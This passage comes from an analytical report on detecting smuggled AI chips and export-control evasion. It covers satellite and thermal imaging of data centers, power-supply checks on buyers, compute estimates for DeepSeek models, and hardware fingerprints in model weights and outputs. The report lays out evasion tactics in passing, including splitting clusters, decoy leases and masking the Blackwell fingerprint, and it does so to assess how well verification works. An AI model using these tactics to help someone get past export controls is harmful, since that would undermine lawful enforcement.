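Misidentifying the equipment can cause a worse error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

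Other records help catch such mistakes. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. Their combined power often matches the site's peak demand, though the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. Epoch AI also uses drone video and thermal images to identify equipment and see whether a site is running. It had six estimates for each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

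These methods work best once somebody knows where to look. Epoch AI located Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper reported that they were there. On 6 November 2026 it estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the 96 sites are in the United States. Epoch AI expects to have missed many sites below 100 MW, and a site would be especially hard to find if its owner avoided publicity and its country did not put permits online.

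### Ajman and Memphis

Analysts can also use satellite images to check a company's claims about its own site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was at best nearly complete in August.

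Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Its timetable also changed, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026. A chip seller could use the same comparison, although this case has nothing to do with smuggling. If a customer had asked for 100 MW of servers at Ajman in the summer of 2025, free images would have shown that the building was not ready for them.

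The second case study is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, which has about 200,000 AI chips. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size as the 150 MW one, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later announced an increase of that amount. An outsider could therefore estimate the site's grid supply at about 300 MW without seeing inside.

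But 200,000 H100s would need 350 to 400 MW at peak by the calculation above, and Colossus did not rely only on the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but an aerial survey in the spring of 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image showed 12 by October. The probable breach was visible because the permits covered a set number of turbines, which could be counted from the air. Chip rules are harder to check this way because aerial and satellite images don't show what is in the racks.

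### Thermal images

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, so they show construction better than operation. A finished data center looks much the same whether its chips are running or not yet installed. Thermal cameras detect infrared radiation from warm surfaces, which can help show whether the site is operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal images to investors who want to know when a site starts working. SatVu sells these images, so its claims need independent tests. The company's second satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across, enough to separate a large cooling plant from the building beside it.

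The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal satellite images of data centers as a subject for future research. A thermal image shows surface temperature, which does not convert directly into megawatts. Weather affects surface temperature, and a cooling tower gives off much of its heat as water vapor. Repeated images of one site are probably more useful than a single image, because they can show when a new section of cooling equipment warms up.

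*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, August 2024) called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding hidden data centers, arguing that the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask. It also proposed measuring a site's energy use, openly or through espionage, to estimate how much computing it does, but warned that such measurements might detect only large violations. Later work supports this warning more than the optimism about infrared imaging.

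### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. Among other evidence, they cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample only weakly supports a threshold of exactly 10 MW. The four sites the program missed were the only ones below 10 MW, and none was larger than 3.2 MW, so the program might find some sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

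The false-positive rate also matters when searching a whole country. If a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce 10,000 false flags. By comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the whole world had only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW.

Cooling equipment gives a better reason to expect a limit of about this size:

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
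|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centers and some heavy industry |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square meters of building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A data center with 1,000 H100e has no cooling towers, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

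Many of the documented smuggling cases are too small to find this way. A server with eight B300s has roughly 18 H100e. Even if one buyer had put all 74 servers in the Taiwanese case in the same place, they would come to about 1,300 H100e and draw about 1.3 MW. The 176 H800s in Shanghai would need about a quarter of a megawatt.

Even the 115,000 chips planned for western China would average only 3,200 at each of the three dozen sites. If they were all H100s, an average site would need 4.6 MW of IT power. Some sites would be larger, and new buildings in the desert are easier to notice than a few racks in Shenzhen. But Bloomberg learned about the chips from documents, and images alone could not have identified them.

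### Concealment, splitting and look-alikes

Wasil and colleagues write that an owner could hide a data center by putting it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant, where heat and power lines attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult to hide 100,000 H100 equivalents but do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

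On-site generation keeps a site's power consumption out of the utility's records, and Koopmanschap and Barten call this fairly straightforward at any scale. However, it may make other checks easier. Generators can make a site more visible from the air, as the turbines in Memphis did, and they need fuel and, in many places, a permit.

Splitting the chips among several buildings is harder to counter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers. In their example, a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They think a government could hide many such clusters and connect them to train one large model. Twenty clusters would provide 100,000 H100s. A determined government could afford this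 even if the split raised the cost of training by 30%.

Splitting chips across sites matters less if the customer only wants to run finished models for many users, because separate sites can answer separate requests with little communication between them. Many buyers of smuggled chips could therefore use small sites without losing speed.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips become more efficient, citing growth in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. After five years at that rate, a 10 MW site would have about ten times the computing capacity, so a detection limit fixed at 10 MW would miss about ten times as much computing. More than 80% of data-center power went to work other than AI when they wrote, so inspectors who searched for buildings would spend much of their time at sites without AI chips. In contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the chips.

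Scher and Thiergart's argument is convincing for chips that manufacturers haven't made yet. It is less helpful for chips that have already been smuggled, because a register that begins at the factory would show only their last declared location. Scher and Thiergart accept that governments would also benefit from monitoring data centers. They also had in mind a government that hides sites from foreign inspectors. A Chinese company with smuggled chips has less need to hide its building, because it may be breaking no Chinese law and can say its chips are lawful.

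Cryptocurrency mines are the most obvious look-alikes for AI data centers because they also draw steady power day and night and give off a lot of heat. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Aluminum smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, so a flat electricity load is not enough to identify a data center.

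Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records. They treat the two sources as independent, although a cryptocurrency mine can look suspicious in both. The combination is most useful against owners who hide only one signal. For example, a building that looks like an ordinary warehouse but draws 10 MW is worth visiting, as is one with a large cooling plant but no grid connection of matching size.

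### Whose chips draw the power?

Even a perfect measurement of power would not show whether the chips were obtained lawfully. A 50 MW data center in China could contain A100s from before the controls, licensed H200s, Huawei accelerators or smuggled B300s. A photograph of the alleged DeepSeek cluster in Inner Mongolia could confirm that the data center existed, but not how its owner got the chips. Lawful AI companies also need large amounts of power, so the likelihood ratio of a large load as evidence of evasion is close to 1.

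The usual way to infer which chips a data center contains works poorly for detecting evasion. When Epoch AI does not know what a site contains, it looks up which chips the owner bought and assumes that they went into service about three months later. This is reasonable for Google or Microsoft, but if a company conceals its purchases, an analyst could assume that the building holds the lawful chips on record and find no violation.

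Remote use is even harder to detect. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor has an estimated 473 MW of IT power, making it the fifth largest in Epoch AI's database. A satellite can confirm that a site this large exists, but Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a data center, even when it knows the building well.

National electricity figures are no better. One published estimate puts the total capacity smuggled into China at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. At 10 MW per 10,000 H100e, that capacity would need about 0.3 to 1.6 GW of IT power. The range would be about 0.2 to 1.3 GW at Abilene's ratio, or 0.4 to 2.3 GW if the chips were all H100s. Cooling would add 20 to 40%, but idle time would reduce the average by a similar amount, so 0.3 to 1.6 GW is also a fair guess at the average load.

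The International Energy Agency estimated that Chinese data centers of all kinds used roughly 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of about 11 GW. The smuggled chips would account for 3% to 14% of a load that size, and a smaller share now that the load has grown. Epoch AI's comparison of planned American data centers with China's power supply implies that China generates about 1,200 GW on average. The smuggled chips would use at most 0.13% of that, far too little to notice in national statistics.

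In principle, an analyst could use power to estimate the number of chips in every AI data center in China, then subtract the lawful chips from the total. Random errors at individual sites would partly cancel, but an error in the assumed power per chip would affect every site in the same direction. If the sites' IT power totaled 5 GW, a shared error of 20% would be 1 GW, or 1 million H100e by the rule of thumb, which is most of the width of the published range.

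A building's power supply limits how many chips it can run. For example, 50,000 smuggled H100s would need more than 70 MW of IT power, so a claim that they were running in a building with a 10 MW supply would be false. A large enough supply would make the claim possible but would not confirm it.

### Does the buyer have enough power?

The same reasoning makes a useful test of a buyer outside China. Before shipping, a seller can compare the order with the site where the buyer says it will install the chips:

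*most chips the site can run = spare site power ÷ site power per chip*

Suppose a cloud company in Southeast Asia orders 2,000 servers with eight H100s each. The 16,000 chips need 23 MW of IT power and 28 to 33 MW for the whole site. If the company has only 5 MW of spare site power, it can run at most about 2,900 of them. At least 13,000 chips must be going somewhere else or into storage.

If a buyer's declared site lacks the power to run the chips it ordered, that is much better evidence of diversion than a large power load in China. Few lawful buyers pay for chips they cannot switch on, because Nvidia and its competitors frequently release faster models and idle chips lose value. Checking the site's power supply would have been a natural test for a buyer such as the Thai company OBON. A seller can do this before shipping, when refusing the order still prevents diversion.

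Space and cooling matter as well as total power. A building with enough electricity overall may supply only 10 kilowatts to each rack, which is about enough for one eight-chip H100 server. Such a building could not run a rack of 72 Blackwell chips without major changes, so an order for these racks should include plans for liquid cooling. The seller can ask for the electricity contract and the floor plan and compare them with recent satellite images, since a buyer can easily forge a letter from a utility but would struggle to explain a missing substation.

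Another check is whether the data center will be ready when the servers arrive. If delivery is due in three months and the building has no roof, the buyer should be able to say where the servers will be stored. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation. Construction may be late, as at Ajman, the seller may deliver in stages, or the buyer may have space in several data centers. A mismatch is a strong reason to hold the shipment and ask questions, but it does not prove that the buyer intends to divert the servers.

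An investigator can also apply the test to past purchases. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported would need about 180 MW, or about 250 MW if the company paid 30% less per watt. Investigators could compare this with the capacity that Megaspeed owned or rented. They would need to identify the particular buildings and Megaspeed's share of each. Johor's total capacity would not help, since the Nusajaya site alone has more than enough.

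A smuggler can still pass this check by renting a suitable building, showing it to the seller and sending the chips elsewhere. Renting space for a few months costs far less than building a data center, which Epoch AI estimates at about $12 billion per gigawatt, or some $280 million for the 23 MW in the example. A smuggler might also show the seller another company's electricity contract, so the seller should confirm the lease with the landlord.

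Checking the site's power use after delivery makes evasion harder. At normal use, the 16,000 chips should raise the site's average load by about 17 to 26 MW. If the meter shows only 2 MW six months later, most of the chips are idle or gone. If the utility will not share meter data, thermal images could give a rougher estimate. But the buyer could fill the space with bitcoin miners, which would draw the expected power and earn back some of the buyer's costs.

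Several buyers could also cite the same spare power to justify their orders. If a data center has 30 MW to spare and three customers each order 25 MW of chips for it, every order looks plausible to a seller who sees only one of them. A regulator that collected the declared addresses from all sellers could add up the orders for each building and find 75 MW of chips assigned to one with 30 MW to spare.

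## Unexpected model releases

Investigators can also study the AI models that companies release. Training a large model takes a lot of computation, so a company that releases a model its known chips could not have trained may have had other chips.

The inference has five steps:

1. Measure the model's ability, usually with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.
2. Estimate the training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation.
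3. Convert that into a number of chips running for a certain time.
4. Estimate how many chips the developer could lawfully use, including rented ones.
5. Subtract the lawful chips from the chips needed.

The third step uses this formula:

*chips needed = training computation ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilization × training time)*

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. In large training runs it is typically 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills gaps in its database of AI models. That range adds little uncertainty to an estimate of how many chips a developer used. Training time adds more, because 1,000 chips can do the same work in six months as 3,000 in two. The number of chips the developer could lawfully use is also often unknown, since rental contracts are private. But the largest error usually comes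 from estimating the training computation, at least when the developer publishes few details.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a developer needed 10,000 chips for a model, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. The true number could then be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000. If the developer could lawfully use between 5,000 and 20,000 chips, it may have needed as many as 95,000 more, or none.

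### Estimating training computation

The best method uses the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. For each token of text, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in total:

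*training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count when estimating training compute.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed and the utilization. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's size where it can, because developers often don't report utilization.

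When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, analysts can compare its benchmark scores with those of models whose training computation is known. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rise about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in computation. On that trend, a model that scores 6 points higher than expected would have needed about 3.2 times as much computation. But Denain also found that newer models, including DeepSeek's R1, beat older ones, so a higher score than expected may come from better methods rather than hidden chips.

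Epoch AI suggests comparing a model only with others of similar efficiency. That is sensible for filling in a database, but a smuggling investigator often has no independent evidence of the developer's efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale without assuming any relation between ability and computation. Such a scale makes estimates of a model's ability more reliable, but it doesn't make it any easier to infer computation from ability.

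Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three labels, which it intends as 90% confidence intervals:

| Label | Possible error in either direction | If the best estimate is 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 1,000 to 9,000 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 300 to 30,000 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | about 100 to 93,000 |

The last column assumes that the chip type, utilization and training time are known exactly. Even the best label covers a ninefold range, so a developer could understate its chip count by half without standing out.

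### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $5.6 million. These figures cover only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If DeepSeek did that much computation in the 2.664 million chip-hours it reports for the main stage of training, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. An H800 can do almost 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so utilization was about 35%, well within the normal range. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the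 chip's peak speed is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilization was about 17%. The reported hours are therefore physically plausible.

This check would expose an impossible claim but not a small lie. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but outsiders can't verify the numbers of training tokens and GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American model that was no better but took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. The paper credits DeepSeek's better algorithms, though it notes that some people doubt the company's figures. Most of the difference arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times V3's 37 billion. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, and the two companies got almost the same amount of arithmetic out of each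 chip-hour. V3's main achievement was to match Llama with so few active parameters, which anyone can test on the published model.

Chinese companies could lawfully buy H800s until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 without breaking the rules. Even if it had used three times as many chips as it reported, the total would have been only about 6,100 H800s. V3 surprised people because they had misjudged how much computation such a model required.

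### Claims of a larger stock

In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. It thought about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s, and most of the rest were H20s, a slower model made for China. That April, the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party added 10,000 older A100s and put the total at 60,000 or more. The committee relied on SemiAnalysis, so the two figures are not independent.

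DeepSeek's report of 2,048 chips covers a single training run, so it is consistent with a total of 50,000 for everything the company could use. The company also needs chips to run experiments and answer customers' queries. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek ran its finished V3 and R1 models on H800s, each of which generated about 1,850 tokens a second. At that rate, a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would need about 6,300 H800s to generate them alone.

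The larger stock doesn't necessarily involve smuggling either. DeepSeek could have bought the A100s and H800s before the controls covered them, and the H20s until April 2025. Of the chips on the list, only the H100s could never be lawfully sold to DeepSeek in China. If the estimate is right, they make up about a fifth of the Hopper chips, and DeepSeek could have been renting some of them abroad.

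When an American official claimed in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, Nvidia replied that its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia knows its direct customers better than any outsider, but it has a commercial interest in the answer and may not know where chips go after they are resold. Later that year, The Information reported that smugglers had equipped data centers outside China, passed inspections, and then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia called this far-fetched and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it.

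### The official's claim about V4

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the Hopper generation and are barred from China under US rules. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

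The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. That prediction makes the accusation harder to test, because a lack of such signs could mean either that DeepSeek had removed them or that it had never used Blackwells.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a larger model called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. The V3 report's abstract gives the number of chip-hours, but the V4 abstract doesn't. The description of V4's training set-up lists tokens, batch sizes and learning rates, but not the number of chips. The model sizes and token counts still allow an estimate of chip-hours. The table assumes that each H800 would do as much arithmetic per hour as it did for V3.

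| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training computation (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| H800-hours | 2.7 million | 2.0 million | 7.9 million |
| H800s needed to finish in 60 days | 1,850 | 1,400 | 5,500 |

V4-Pro thus took about three times as much computation as V3. DeepSeek could have done the main training stage in two months with 5,500 H800s, roughly half the number that SemiAnalysis believed it had. The estimate leaves out failed runs, the extra arithmetic for very long texts and the later training stages, which were more elaborate for V4 than for V3. Including these could double the estimate or raise it further, but the size of V4 does not by itself indicate that DeepSeek used banned chips.

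The report mentions hardware mainly in connection with software. DeepSeek tested a method for overlapping calculation with communication between chips, and it worked on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had not put the two companies' chips in the same testing framework before. Tom's Hardware stated that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascend chips, but a successful test of one method on Ascend doesn't show that. Other passages point to Nvidia, since DeepSeek checked its programs against versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and used a feature that Nvidia introduced with Hopper. Those details fit lawful H800s as well as Blackwells.

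### A fingerprint in the weights

The first published technical evidence came on 12 November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Unemployment Labs is a nonprofit research group led by Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI. The paper's method uses only the model weights that Chinese companies publish.

Before training starts, a developer sets the model's weights to random numbers. These usually come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The chip's cores fill in different parts of the model at the same time, so the arrangement of the numbers depends partly on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the weights, but a faint trace of the original arrangement can remain. Unemployment Labs tried many combinations of seed and hardware and looked for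 the one that best reproduced the trace.

A very faint trace is enough because there are so many weights. Suppose the finished weights have a correlation of 0.001 with the original numbers. Over 100 million weights, a wrong guess would typically give a correlation of about 0.0001 by chance, so the right combination would stand out clearly even in a search through billions of candidates.

Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* lists six models released since April 2026 that matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. DeepSeek's V4-Flash and MiniMax's M3 matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores. V4-Pro, Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. Unemployment Labs also reproduced the V4-Flash and Kimi K3 patterns on Blackwell chips.

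Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the group tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. Even with no mistakes in 24 tests, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%, but random errors are unlikely to fall only on the newest models from four companies. Owen (2026) reports in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the group ruled out an AMD chip as the source for only one model. This matters because BIS can license AMD's MI325X for China.

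The method also can't tell lawful Hopper chips from banned ones, because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same fingerprint. It therefore would not have helped settle the argument over DeepSeek's H100s.

More importantly, the fingerprint identifies only the chip that created the starting numbers, and a developer can create those on one machine and train the model on others. Most would use the same cluster for both, so the fingerprint makes training on Blackwells likely. Unemployment Labs presents this as an inference, not proof.

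The official was apparently right that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but DeepSeek either did not try to remove the traces or missed these ones. It can't remove them now because copies of the weights are all over the internet. The developer of a future model could easily avoid leaving the fingerprint by creating the starting numbers on an H800 or an ordinary processor, then moving them to a Blackwell cluster for training. Now that the method is public, the absence of the fingerprint from a new model will be much weaker evidence that its developer did not use Blackwells than it would have been in October.

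Unemployment Labs also estimated that five training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwells, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000, according to Barik. The estimate depends on assumptions about training time and efficiency, as in the third step of the inference. Financial Express puts the cost of some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million each, which is about 2,900 to 4,300 chips at $70,000 per chip. That is a reasonable size for V4-Pro, because the 5,500 H800s in the table correspond to about 2,400 Blackwells if each B300 has about 2.25 times the computing capacity of an H800.

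### Could the developers have obeyed the rules?

There are several ways to explain a strong Chinese model without smuggling, and they fit the evidence on V4 to very different degrees.

**Rental abroad** is the explanation that fits best. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that Chinese companies can use Blackwells remotely in countries such as Malaysia. The companies would have needed only a contract, and V4 came out seven months before the remote-access rule. Financial Express cites a report of 36,000 Blackwells installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is three times as many as Unemployment Labs estimated for all five training runs.

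The official's statement that DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia counts against this. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, citing American intelligence, said Moonshot had used banned chips. Neither man published evidence of where the chips were. The disputed documents describe Moonshot renting 32 B300 servers inside China, but those servers would hold only 256 chips, far too few to train Kimi K3 in a few months.

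**Better algorithms** helped. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, when processing a text of a million tokens. Such savings reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so a good model is poor evidence of a large hidden stock. But efficient software does not produce the technical traces of a Blackwell chip, so it cannot explain that finding. A company with good algorithms also still benefits from better chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

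**Distillation** means training a model on another model's outputs. The official told Reuters that DeepSeek had probably distilled models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar allegations. If so, DeepSeek benefited from computation that its competitors had paid for, and an analyst who infers the number of chips it needed from V4's ability will overestimate it. Distilling these models may break the competitors' terms of use but not a chip rule.

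Distillation probably affects the training computation less than the debate suggests. If DeepSeek had collected a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, that would be 0.006% of the text V4-Pro trained on. Such examples can teach a model a lot about reasoning or writing code, because a stronger model has already worked out the answers, but they don't replace the trillions of tokens that give the model its general knowledge. Distillation also doesn't change the estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is based on V4's size and token count rather than its ability.

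Developers also distill their own models. V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 series, and V4 combines what several specialist models learned separately. When the teacher models are the developer's own, the analyst should add the computation for them to the estimate, because the developer had to supply it.

Licensed H200s came too late for V4, because shipments had not begun when DeepSeek released the preview in April. Using H200s would also have left traces characteristic of Hopper chips.

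DeepSeek may have used **Huawei chips** for part of the work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the V4 models on a large Ascend system, so Huawei's hardware can handle at least the later stages of training. But a model created entirely on Ascend chips should not match a Blackwell. DeepSeek could have created and trained the base model on Nvidia hardware, then used Ascend chips to refine it or run it for customers.

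### How far behind are Chinese models?

A model that trails the best American models by a year is much less surprising than one that equals them, because methods improve and spread in the meantime. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, a developer that reaches that level six months late needs 58% of the original computation, and one that reaches it a year late needs 33%.

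*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, based on standard benchmarks where V4-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests of longer practical tasks, V4-Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. DeepSeek chose the tests and evaluated its own model, so the lag may be longer. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

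A lag of a few months is compatible with all the explanations above. The lag also depends on money, talent and data as well as chips, so a shorter lag would not show that more chips had reached China.

### Identifying chips from a model's answers

If a company doesn't publish a model's weights, investigators can still send the model questions. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is exactly 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. A large model does billions of such calculations, and the differences can build up until the model outputs a different word.

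Zhang, Foerster and colleagues used these differences to identify hardware (*Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, 2024). They asked models for random words and recorded the probabilities the models gave each possible next token. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on patterns in the digits. It picked the right one of 18 combinations of three Nvidia chips, two number formats and three software versions 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. In a more realistic test on rented cloud servers, it was right more than 99% of the time.

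These results required running a copy of the same model on each candidate chip. When Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on language models it had not seen before, it could only try to identify which of four number formats was in use. Its accuracy ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The pattern also changes with the number of requests a server handles at once, and an operator can hide the pattern by adding random noise.

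Many companies don't reveal the probabilities, so Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text of the answers. They tested 30 set-ups with A100s, H100s and L4s, a smaller Nvidia chip. Their prompts included yes-or-no questions that a model found hard to decide and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times. With randomness in the model's answers switched off, they identified the chip every time, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. With more normal amounts of randomness, accuracy fell to between 58% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing. They also needed to know which model was running and have reference copies of it, which is possible for DeepSeek's published models but not for a company's secret ones.

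This would be a limited test for evasion even if it were perfectly accurate. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish between two Nvidia graphics cards with very similar designs. The H800 and H100 are probably just as hard to tell apart, since they do arithmetic in the same way and differ mainly in the speed of their links, but only the H800 was lawful to sell to China in mid-2023.

The answers also come from the hardware that serves the model, not the hardware that trained it. The weights are a file, so a company can train a model on Blackwells in one country and run it on Ascends in another. SemiAnalysis reports that V4 ran on Huawei and AMD chips as well as Nvidia's soon after its release. If DeepSeek's own service showed the pattern of an H100, that would be evidence that it was using H100s to serve customers at the time, but not evidence of how it had trained the model. The H100s could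 also be in a rented data center abroad.

### What if no model is surprising?

If Chinese developers stopped releasing surprising models, officials might take that as evidence that the controls were working. The strength of that evidence would depend on how often developers with smuggled chips release such models. Suppose 30% of them do so in a given year, compared with 20% of developers without smuggled chips. If a developer releases none that year, the odds that it has smuggled chips fall by only an eighth, from even to 7 to 8.

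DeepSeek's record suggests that a model's power to surprise is only loosely connected to the use of banned chips. V3 and R1 shook stock markets in early 2025, although V3 needed no banned chips. V4 was less surprising, since it was only three times as large a project as V3 and by DeepSeek's account still trailed the leaders, but it is the one with the Blackwell fingerprint. After V3, analysts also assumed that Chinese developers were efficient, so a later model would have to be much better to raise the same suspicion.

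A company can also keep its best model private or release it late. Many uses of smuggled chips never lead to a new model. A cloud company can rent them out to run existing models, a university can share eight of them among its researchers, and the Chinese cyber unit that wanted four A100 servers for cracking passwords would have had no model to release.

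## How the known cases came to light

Enforcement cases are the best available, though imperfect, check on these signals because investigators name a seller, a buyer and often a route. An analyst can then see whether prices, listings, trade records, power use or a model release had already pointed to the same companies. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. A charge is only an accusation, and the defendants in the largest case deny theirs.

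### Supermicro and OBON

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men connected with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

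The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors gave a value for the allegedly diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China.

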